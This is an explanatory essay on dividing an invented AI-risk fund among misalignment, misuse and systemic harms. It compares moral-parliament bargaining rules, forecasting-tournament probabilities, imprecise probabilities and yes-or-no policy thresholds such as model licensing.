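The exact proportions depend on value being linear in money. With the modified logarithmic returns used earlier, where *a* is $5 million, the Nash split is about 18.5/27.5/54. The probabilities still have no effect, but the smaller delegations get more than their share of seats because money does more good where little has been spent. Lloyd shows that a delegation can lose out if its returns diminish faster than its opponent's. In his example, a delegation with 60% credence and square-root returns would accept as little as 36%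 of the money to avoid a lottery over the whole budget, while its opponent, with linear returns, would accept no less than 40%. Nash bargaining then splits the money about equally, despite the 60/40 credences. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace, the shares stay proportional whatever the returns, unless the delegates trade.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that in the linear case, oddly, the rule is indifferent between splitting the money and using a weighted lottery to decide which view gets all of it, because each view expects the same amount of good either way. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery. The AI fund's directors would presumably not replace their budget with a lottery that had a 60% chance of giving everything to systemic harms. If they object because returns diminish, they have dropped the assumption that made the shares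 exactly proportional.

### Deals between delegations

Bargaining can also lead to budgets that no formula based on separate shares would produce. Suppose a joint project, such as hardening critical infrastructure, helps with both misalignment and misuse. Each delegation values a dollar spent on its favorite project at one unit, and the misalignment and misuse delegations each value a dollar spent on the joint project at 0.7 units.

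| | Misalignment delegates | Misuse delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends its own money | 15 units | 25 units |
| Both pool their $40 million | 28 units | 28 units |

Neither delegation would fund the project alone, because each values a dollar spent on it at only 70 cents. If they pool their money, both do better, and the $60 million for systemic harms is unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same figure in an abstract example, where two views each consider a compromise 70% as good as their favorite option. Nash bargaining selects that compromise for any division of credence between 30/70 and 70/30. The misalignment delegates hold 15 of the two delegations' 40 seats, or 37.5%, which is within that range, so full pooling is the Nash solution if neither side gets anything without a deal.

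In a marketplace, delegations that reach no deal spend their own money, which favors the larger one. The misuse delegates would get 25 units on their own and gain only 3 from full pooling, while the misalignment delegates would gain 13. Maximizing the unweighted product of the gains, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, would set aside about $4.3 million for misuse alone and put the remaining $35.7 million into the joint project. Misalignment would then get 25 units and misuse 29.3.

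Rethink Priorities suggests a rule of thumb that a compromise project must be at least half as good as each side's favorite. It doubts that many projects will pass this test when the sides want to help very different groups. Many AI policies might do better, because defenses against misuse and misalignment overlap more than animal welfare and global health do.

Delegations may accept a much worse compromise if they would otherwise work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is equally torn between a view that wants more children to be born and one that wants fewer. If each view spends half the money, the two programs cancel out. On either view, malaria nets do only three-tenths as much good per dollar as the program it prefers, but Nash bargaining gives them the whole budget because both views gain more from the nets than from programs that cancel out. Delegates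 who want to speed up AI development and delegates who want to slow it down might similarly agree to spend their money on security.

Delegates can make bets too. In an example from Rethink Priorities, the delegates for a view focused on the long-term future expect rapid progress in AI. They might ask for more money now and promise to repay it to global health if the progress doesn't come. The bet looks good to them because they think repayment is unlikely, and delegates who expect slower progress may also like their side of it. Probabilities affect the budget here only because delegates disagree about them. This leaves open whether people who disagree only about forecasts should have separate delegations.

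### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built an online Moral Parliament Tool that lets users compare several of these rules. Users choose which views get seats and then apply a rule to 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Each view is described by five things: who counts, whether future people matter, whether preventing harm comes before creating benefits, what makes a life or a society good, and how much risk is acceptable. Each project has a scale and a set of chances of succeeding, failing or backfiring. The scale is the value the project would probably produce if it succeeded and everything it did were fully valued. Facts about the world are set for each project rather than each view, so the same odds apply under every view.

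The tool's developers used it to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other moral theories that judge acts by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with duty-based theories. The developers gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarian views and the rest to views further from utilitarianism, with a large delegation for an egalitarian view that represented people focused on animals. They then compared nine projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

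| Rule | What the modeled parliament funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly work on global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Delegates in the tool rank projects rather than budgets, so ranked-choice voting, in which the lowest-ranked options drop out one at a time, funds a single project. The marketplace and Nash bargaining gave similar results because delegates rarely found a deal that every party preferred to spending its own money.

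In another experiment, the developers gave all the views equal representation and evaluated an invented charity called the Cassandra Fund, which raises awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale was more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, yet it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. After the developers increased its scale tenfold, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favored it, but approval voting still didn't.

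The change under Nash bargaining is consistent with the result that probabilities drop out, because the developers raised the value of one project, not of everything a delegate cares about. Delegates who had preferred another project could now prefer the Cassandra Fund and spend their money on it. Those who count only people alive today still had no reason to, because they don't value a longer future, however large it is. Under approval voting, a project needs to satisfy many delegates, so stronger support from those who already approve of it makes no difference.

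The experiment changed scale rather than probability. Multiplying either by ten has the same effect on a delegation that maximizes expected value, but a risk-averse delegation might respond differently. The projects are hypothetical, and the tool's developers found it hard to agree on the numbers. They built the tool mainly for teaching, so it is better evidence about how the rules differ than about where to donate. They concluded that, for the views popular among effective altruists, disputed facts about projects matter at least as much as moral uncertainty.

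### How much each rule responds to a changed probability

The table shows misalignment's share of the invented fund at three probabilities of misalignment, with seats split 15/25/60 throughout. Delegates care only about their own risk except in the third row, where the 60 delegates for systemic harms also count deaths from misalignment. Returns follow a square root under approval voting, are linear under Nash bargaining, and are logarithmic otherwise.

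| Rule | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a parliament | 59% | 93% | 99% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, measured in deaths | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| Marketplace, with some shared concerns | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| Marketplace or Nash bargaining, without shared concerns | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Approval voting | at most 36% | at most 36% | at most 36% |
| My Favourite Theory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

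Expected choiceworthiness responds most to the probability, but only because the fund measures everything in deaths. Where views have no common scale, some philosophers create one by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every view. This removes the effect of the probability, as Nash bargaining does. With the modified logarithmic returns, the split is about 12/24/64 at any probability.

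The marketplace and Nash bargaining come next, because they respond only when delegates change their minds about what to buy. In the third row, the delegates for systemic harms know that misalignment already has $15 million from its own delegation. They add nothing as long as they believe its probability is below 1 in 8,000. Above that, they start moving their $60 million, and at 1% they keep less than $4 million of it for systemic harms. The earlier formula gives the same 1 in 8,000 for a 15/25/60 split. Here it is a threshold that the delegates actually act on, because they compare the two risks by expected loss.

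So the probabilities drop out of the calculation only if each delegation cares about just one risk, and hardly anybody holds a moral view like that. Someone who wants to prevent deaths from misaligned AI would normally want to prevent deaths from bioweapons too. People who put systemic harms first might care more about freedom than survival, but most would still want to prevent human extinction.

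Approval voting usually responds less. A higher probability matters only if it moves some delegates across their threshold for approving a budget, and then the result can change suddenly. Under My Favourite Theory, a new probability has no effect unless it affects the leading view. If the leading view were instead one that counts all deaths equally, the fund's budget would follow the first row of the table, and My Favourite Theory would respond as strongly as expected value does, moving from the bottom of this ranking to near the top.

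### Seats, factions and failed talks

A fund must decide which views are in the parliament before it can apply any rule. Doubling misalignment's seats from 15 to 30 doubles its money under proportional Nash bargaining, so directors who already know what budget they want can choose seats that produce it. The survey behind Rethink Priorities' model doesn't solve this problem, because it recorded which views members of one movement identified with, not how credible those views are.

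Defenders can reply that every method for dealing with moral uncertainty needs credences, including expected choiceworthiness, and that seats at least make them visible and open to argument. Giving seats to a moral view also needn't involve a forecast. Directors could give 15% of the seats to the view that preventing extinction matters more than anything else without deciding how likely extinction is. But they would need a forecast to decide how many seats to give people who think misalignment is likely.

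How a fund groups views also matters. Newberry and Ord criticize My Favourite Theory because its recommendation depends on this grouping. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions at 9% each, and 10% in egoism would have to follow egoism. Weighted Nash bargaining avoids the problem, because two identical delegations with 10% and 15% of the weight have the same influence as one with 25%. The unweighted version still has the problem. In the marketplace deal over the joint project, splitting the misuse delegation into two identical halves would raise the money set aside for misuse from about $4.3 million to about $9 million.

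But even the weighted version doesn't determine whether two similar views should share a delegation. Suppose the fund merged its misalignment and misuse delegates into one catastrophe delegation that minimized expected deaths. The budget would change from 15/25/60 to about 39/1/60, as it did when the fund used worldviews as buckets, even though no delegate had lost a seat and no probability had changed.

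The disagreement point may be the hardest choice to defend. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider three options for the disagreement point, which are the worst available outcome for every view, a lottery that lets one view decide, and doing nothing. In the linear case, Nash bargaining gives each risk its fallback amount and then divides the remaining money in proportion to seats. If, without an agreement, the fund's donor would put $40 million into systemic harms and withhold the rest, the split would be 9/15/76.

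The fallback can also make the shares depend on the probability again. Suppose that, without an agreement, the donor would spend $50 million by expected value and keep the rest. Bargaining would then give misalignment 54% of the budget at a probability of 1%, but only 37% at 0.1%. The bargaining rule is no more sensitive to the probability than before, but the delegates start from an allocation calculated from probabilities.

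Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the marketplace has a natural disagreement point, at which each view spends its fair share. This is plausible for a foundation whose departments control their own budgets but, as Rethink Priorities observes, less so for a single person, whose beliefs don't own money. The marketplace also assumes that fair shares are proportional to credence, which is the result it is supposed to justify. Its defenders can say that they are making an intuition precise rather than proving it, and Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that the intuition inspired their theory.

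Bargains also depend on how many decisions are negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman with 50% credence in each of two views. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The money matters much more on one view, and the killing matters much more on the other. If she treats the choices separately, Nash bargaining has her flip a coin for each. If she treats them together, each view can prevail on the choice that matters more to it, so she doesn't kill and she spends the money on extinction risk. The AI fund's delegates might likewise reach different budgets if they negotiated each year separately than if they negotiated ten years at once. Policies that can't be split into shares would give them still more to trade.

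Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should bargain over every plan they can currently decide on, which includes both of the woman's choices but not the rest of her life. This limit is sensible, but a fund that plans ten years ahead could reach a different agreement from one that plans a single year ahead, even if they had the same views and money.

A parliament that votes can also be inconsistent. With three views of equal weight, a majority can prefer option A to B, B to C and C to A, so the choice depends on which options are put to a vote together. Newberry and Ord think this kind of inconsistency is almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They take expected choiceworthiness seriously partly because it doesn't have this problem.

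### Whether the choice of rule hides the choice of shares

With the same seats and a 1% probability of misalignment, misalignment gets nothing under My Favourite Theory, 15% under Nash bargaining and 81% under expected choiceworthiness. Directors who want a small misalignment budget could therefore choose the rule that produces one and present the result as a fair negotiation. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that uncertainty about moral views leads to further uncertainty about methods, and its tool includes no guidance on which rule to pick.

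In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, one that adjusts each view's scale to give the views an equal say. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they called the comparison an open question. The 12/24/64 split shows that such a version can be as insensitive to the probability of misalignment as bargaining is, so their comparison doesn't show whether the AI fund should let that probability affect the shares.

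Directors can defend a rule by choosing it for reasons unrelated to AI, before they know which risk it will favor. They might use Nash bargaining because they don't believe moral views share a common scale, or because they don't want the view with the most extreme claims to control the budget. If they would use the same rule to divide money between malaria nets and animal welfare, it is harder to accuse them of designing it to keep misalignment's share low.

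They can also answer the charge that their budget hides a low probability of misalignment. The derivation shows that delegates can agree on a 15/25/60 split whether they believe misalignment has a 1% or a 50% chance of happening. But this answer works only if the delegations represent values with no common scale. Like worldview buckets, it can't explain why misuse gets more money than misalignment, because the fund can compare those two risks by expected deaths.

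## Whether rival forecasts should get seats as rival moral views do

Philosophers designed moral parliaments for people who disagree about what matters. People who argue about AI risk often want the same things, such as humanity's survival, and disagree about what AI systems will do. The standard method for handling uncertainty about facts is to maximize expected value, not to bargain. For example, a doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has picks the treatment with the best expected outcome, given how likely each infection is.

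Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that a funder could treat its worldviews either as agents that bargain with one another or as empirical beliefs that each have a probability. Open Philanthropy did not choose between the two at the time. The choice matters a great deal to people who think misalignment is unlikely. They would control part of the budget if the fund treated them as agents, but could only lower its probability of misalignment if it treated their view as a hypothesis.

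### How much of the disagreement is factual

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for the root of each disagreement. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the roots, forecasts for 26%, current facts for 19% and values for 11%. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers catastrophic risks overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

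The 11% probably understates the importance of values in a budget. Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. The method also compares only people discussing the same risk, so it would miss the disagreement between two guests who agreed on the odds of extinction but not on whether it would be worse than permanent tyranny. In arguments about AI companions, which are closer to systemic harms, a third of the disagreements were about values, though that sample was small.

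The Forecasting Research Institute measured the factual disagreement in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 169 participants, including experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th percentile of all the forecasts at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%.

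Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because events would not soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

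In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, 11 concerned about AI and 11 skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were all experts, referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe (including an unrecoverable collapse of civilization) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

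Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, not to anything the skeptics had said. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts. They started from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group thought about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about method, because the skeptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were useful for forecasting.

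The table applies these forecasts to the invented fund, assuming that every catastrophe is caused by misalignment and kills 8 billion people. The fund's other numbers stay the same.

| Forecast | Probability | Share of the fund that maximizes expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | 99.7% |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 99% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 98% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 84% |
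| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 78% |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | 63% |

These probabilities differ by a factor of more than 160, but misalignment gets most of the money under all of them. Only forecasts far below the skeptics' median would produce a small share for misalignment.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026 its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for artificial general intelligence, demandingly defined, of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters were much less worried than experts in 2022, but on this panel they don't expect the technology later. The people and questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the groups disagree mainly about what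 happens once the technology exists.

A funder using such surveys must match each probability to the loss the forecasters considered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If it killed 800 million people, a 1% probability would give misalignment 59% of the fund, the same share as a 0.1% probability of 8 billion deaths.

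### The case against AI risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these numbers. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and using a different set of past accidents might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

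A forecaster can also use a reliable model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from physics how often a large one should occur. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

That leaves personal judgment. The usual evidence for it is a track record, which can't show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never forecast below 1%. By their calculation, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. If the true probability were one in a million, the second forecaster's 1% would move about $93 million of the invented fund to work on misalignment, and no realistic track record would be long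 enough to reveal the mistake.

Evidence about how people answer surveys supports their suspicion. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), the wording of a question in one of the institute's surveys changed the median probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. The median was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, so that factor implies a median of about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of 1 in some number. Depending on the wording, the fund would spend $99 million on misalignment or less than $10,000.

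Narayanan and Kapoor also call the risk of misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. In their essay for the Knight Institute, they group it with the asteroid that briefly had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, because the argument for it depends on assumptions that research could test. For example, the argument may assume that companies will give great power to systems that would already have failed simpler tests.

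This is a good reason to fund research, because learning that a risk is zero would free the money for something else, but it isn't a reason to ignore the risk in the meantime. A government deciding whether to prepare for the asteroid before the final measurements had only the 2% probability to go on, even though later measurements would settle the question. Research may also take a long time to settle the matter. The best question the 2023 groups found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030.

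### Replies to the case

A funder can decline to state a number and still act on one. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They don't present that limit as an estimate of the risk, but a fund that used it would give misalignment 18%, not far from the 15% that began this discussion.

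Another objection came from a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. They reply that people who want a government to restrict others' freedom must justify the probabilities behind the restriction, while people who oppose it don't have to prove that the risk is low.

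This argument is persuasive for a ban on releasing AI models, because a democracy owes the people it restricts an explanation. It is much less persuasive for a charity's budget. The invented fund restricts nobody, and spending $60 million on systemic harms needs as much justification as spending it on misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor say they object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

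Doubt about an estimate can increase the probability a fund should use. Suppose a fund starts with 1%, then decides that the true figure is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle of a forecaster's range may represent their true belief better than the average does. That may be true of how forecasters think, but a fund that maximizes expected value needs the average, because expected loss is proportional to probability. Their better argument is that the errors aren't symmetrical. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A fund that accepts this should lower the published estimates. To reach a 15% share, it would have to divide the superforecasters' median by about 30 and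 the AI experts' by about 240.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose two groups advise the invented fund. One puts the probability of misalignment at 0.1% and the other at 20%, close to the final medians of the real groups in 2023. The fund finds the two groups equally credible, and both accept its other numbers.

If the fund thinks there is a 50% chance that each group is right, the probability is the average of their forecasts, about 10%, and misalignment gets 99% of the money. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two forecasts, is 1.4% and gives misalignment 95%. It is the midpoint in orders of magnitude. Using it can be sensible when every forecaster is making a noisy estimate of the same quantity, but it doesn't follow from believing that one of the two groups is right.

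Very low forecasts also have much more influence on a geometric mean than on an average. If the skeptics changed their estimate to one in a million, the average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.045% and misalignment's share to 39%. If they said zero, the geometric mean would be zero and misalignment would get nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts helps at all, since most of the forecasters may share the same biases.

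The fund could instead give each group half the money, as if the groups held rival moral views. The concerned group would spend nearly all of its $50 million on misalignment. The skeptics would spend 59% of theirs on it, because even at 0.1% misalignment has the largest expected loss of the three risks. Misalignment would get about 79% of the fund.

| How the fund treats the two forecasts | Misalignment | Misuse | Systemic harms |
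|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 10% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean, 1.4% | 95% | 1% | 3% |
| Half the money each, ignoring the other group | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| Half the money each, knowing the other group's plans | 59% | 12% | 29% |

The last row is lower because the skeptics can offset the other group's spending. They think $59 million is the right total for misalignment and can see that about $50 million is already going there, so they add only $9 million and spend the rest of their half on the other two risks. The concerned group wants more for misalignment but has no money left. The fund therefore ends up with the budget the skeptics would have chosen alone, although they control only half the money.

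Separate shares make exaggeration less rewarding. If the concerned group claimed 80% instead of 20%, the average would rise to 40%, but the group's own spending on misalignment would grow by less than $200,000. This could matter in an organization whose staff don't trust one another's numbers. But directors who really think each group has a 50% chance of being right would be accepting many more expected deaths in exchange for this protection. If doubling the money for a risk removes 1% of its expected loss, the 79% budget leads to about 2.3 million more than the 99% one.

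Giving seats to forecasts is also somewhat arbitrary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A director torn between 0.1% and 20% would use the average and give misalignment 99%. It would be odd for the fund to give it only 79% because the same two estimates came from two different people.

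Giving each side seats is less odd when the sides hold different moral views, because people with different values may have no common quantity to average. The two groups here agree about how bad each outcome would be, so seats keep the skeptics' half of the money from being spent according to a probability they reject, rather than protecting anyone's values.

### What a small share requires

A skeptic who wants misalignment to get 15% can't justify it with a probability of 0.1%, because that share implies a probability of about 1 in 8,000. If the fund averages the forecasts, the skeptic must also persuade it to ignore the concerned group almost completely. Even if the skeptics put the probability at zero, the fund would have to think the concerned group had only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being right. Giving the groups separate money wouldn't get the skeptic to 15% either, because half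 the fund would still go almost entirely to misalignment.

Low responsiveness to money could also justify a 15% share. At a probability of 0.1%, that share is best if misalignment is about eight times less responsive than the other risks. Someone might believe this if researchers don't yet know which experiments would help. At the average probability of 10%, misalignment would have to be about 800 times less responsive, which would mean the money achieves almost nothing.

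The skeptic may also disagree about values. If they judge systemic harms to be as bad as 40 million deaths, a 0.1% probability gives misalignment only 16% of the effort. That judgment, rather than the forecast, would give the skeptic a reason to ask for seats in a moral parliament.

Finally, a skeptic can reject the method, holding that nobody should act on an ungrounded probability, whether it is 0.1% or 20%. Karnofsky's point about speculative calculations supports giving such skeptics a separate bucket. But that bucket would need about 85% of the fund for misalignment's share to fall to 15%, if the concerned group controlled the rest. The directors would have to justify that 85% by their confidence in a view about evidence, and that confidence is hard to defend if they would readily act on rough guesses about whether a campaign against surveillance will succeed.

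### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A fund that thinks no single number fits its evidence can describe its belief by a range, such as 0.1% to 20%, without treating any value in it as more likely than another. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. They suit Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint better than an average does, but the fund also needs a rule for turning a range into a budget.

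The most permissive common rule allows any budget that would be best for some probability in the range. Misalignment could then get anything from 59% to 99.7%, and the directors could choose among these shares for other reasons, such as keeping experienced staff. The rule still forbids 15%, because at every probability from 0.1% to 20%, the fund would prevent more expected deaths with the skeptics' 59/12/29 split than with 15/25/60. To permit a 15% share, the range must extend down to about 1 in 8,000, so the skeptic who wouldn't state a probability has to state one for the bottom of the range. If the range includes zero, the fund may give misalignment anything from nothing to almost everything.

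Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each color, and the second has an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they are betting on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because people who thought red was less likely there should prefer that urn when betting on black.

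A simple rule for an ambiguity-averse person is to judge each option by its worst expected result across the range of probabilities. Whatever the fund's budget, the worst case is that misalignment has a 20% probability, so under this rule the fund should spend 99.7% on misalignment rather than favor well-documented harms. A less pessimistic rule compares each budget with the best one for every probability in the range, and selects the budget whose largest shortfall is smallest. That budget gives misalignment about 98%.

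The recommendation reverses if the ambiguity is about whether spending reduces the risk. Suppose the fund thinks misalignment research may reduce the risk substantially or not at all. In the worst case the spending is wasted, so the same worst-case rule gives misalignment research nothing and divides the $100 million between misuse ($29 million) and systemic harms ($71 million). Someone who prefers projects with visible results can therefore defend a small share without claiming that misalignment is unlikely. But the rule is so cautious that it would also reject most early medical research, where the worst case is usually that nothing comes of it.

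In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend robustness, which means choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections meet this standard whether AI turns out to be normal technology or something much more dangerous. Robustness is a reasonable way to choose among projects, but it doesn't determine what share each should get. Misalignment research does no harm if the risk turns out to be zero, but it uses money that could have gone elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor call compromise healthy in research funding, but they don't say how large each side's share should be.

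## Decisions that cannot be split into shares

Directors who disagree about misalignment can still divide $100 million, but a government can't divide a decision about whether a company may publish a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can copy and run the model, so giving them to 15% of the public would make them available to everyone. Licensing rules and pauses in training are easier to adjust, because a law can exempt small models and a pause can be short. But whether a particular model needs a license, or a particular training run goes ahead, is still a yes-or-no decision.

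### Where compromise fails

Policymakers who hear from two camps of experts usually look for a compromise, but Narayanan and Kapoor call this "unlikely to work" in their Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, because some policies reduce one risk and increase another. Their main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and companies can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licenses or banning models with public weights. This might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would also give a few companies more power. Encouraging open models spreads power more widely, but it also makes it easier for someone to release an uncontrollable AI, if such a system is possible. A compromise law could shut out small competitors without keeping dangerous models from spreading.

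Research funding, where they consider compromise "healthy", doesn't have this problem. They think researchers have badly neglected how criminals and terrorists actually use AI. A funder can pay for some studies of that and some of how models deceive their developers, because the two compete for money but don't undo each other.

For policy, they recommend four groups of measures that make society more resilient.

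| Group | Examples | Helps whatever AI turns out to be? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | Support for a free press and fair labor markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Yes |
| Direct defenses | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | No, it could make a superintelligence harder to control |

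Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on them. They also think governments should cautiously pursue the fourth, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That advice depends on how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who put the probability at 20% would probably want governments to do the opposite.

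### The threshold for a yes-or-no policy

Suppose a policy removes a fraction *r* of the risk of misalignment and has a cost *C*, measured in deaths like the loss *L*. If the probability of misalignment is *p*, the policy prevents *r* × *p* × *L* expected deaths. An expected-value maximizer adopts it if that is more than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

A hypothetical licensing law would cut the risk of misalignment by 10% but do harm as bad as 400,000 deaths. If misalignment would kill all 8 billion people, the law breaks even when the probability of misalignment is 400,000 divided by 800 million (10% of 8 billion), which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

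This is also the probability at which misalignment and systemic harms have the same expected loss in the example, because 400,000 is a tenth of the 4 million deaths assigned to systemic harms. The law could therefore be one that makes misalignment 10% less likely and systemic harms 10% worse, the kind of conflict Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Such a trade is worth making only if misalignment has the larger expected loss.

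A vote on the law implies a less precise probability than a budget does. The fund's 15% share implied a probability of 1 in 8,000, while a vote against the law implies only that the probability is below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%). But a wrong vote can do more harm than a badly chosen share, because a rejected law gives no partial protection. If the true probability is 1%, rejecting the law leads to 7.6 million more expected deaths than adopting it, after subtracting the cost. If it is 0.06%, just above the threshold, the difference is 80,000.

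All the forecasting groups in the previous section, including the skeptics at 0.12%, gave probabilities above the 0.05% threshold, so all of them would support the law. If the law removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.5%. The median AI expert, at 3%, would still support it, but the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would not.

The law could also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation may increase the risk of catastrophe, because a defense that relies on one chokepoint fails when somebody leaks a model's weights. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the law cuts the risk by 10% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average reduction is then 2%, and the threshold probability of catastrophe is 0.25%. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average reduction is zero and no probability of catastrophe justifies the law. Someone who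 thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe can therefore still oppose licensing.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

In a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that restrictions have large downsides and achieve little. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its unpredictable new abilities, especially in hacking and biology, justified "extraordinary" action by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

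Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and states could enforce it partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a modest restriction would delay the spread of new capabilities by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to approve each new model or stop researchers from moving abroad. They also recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

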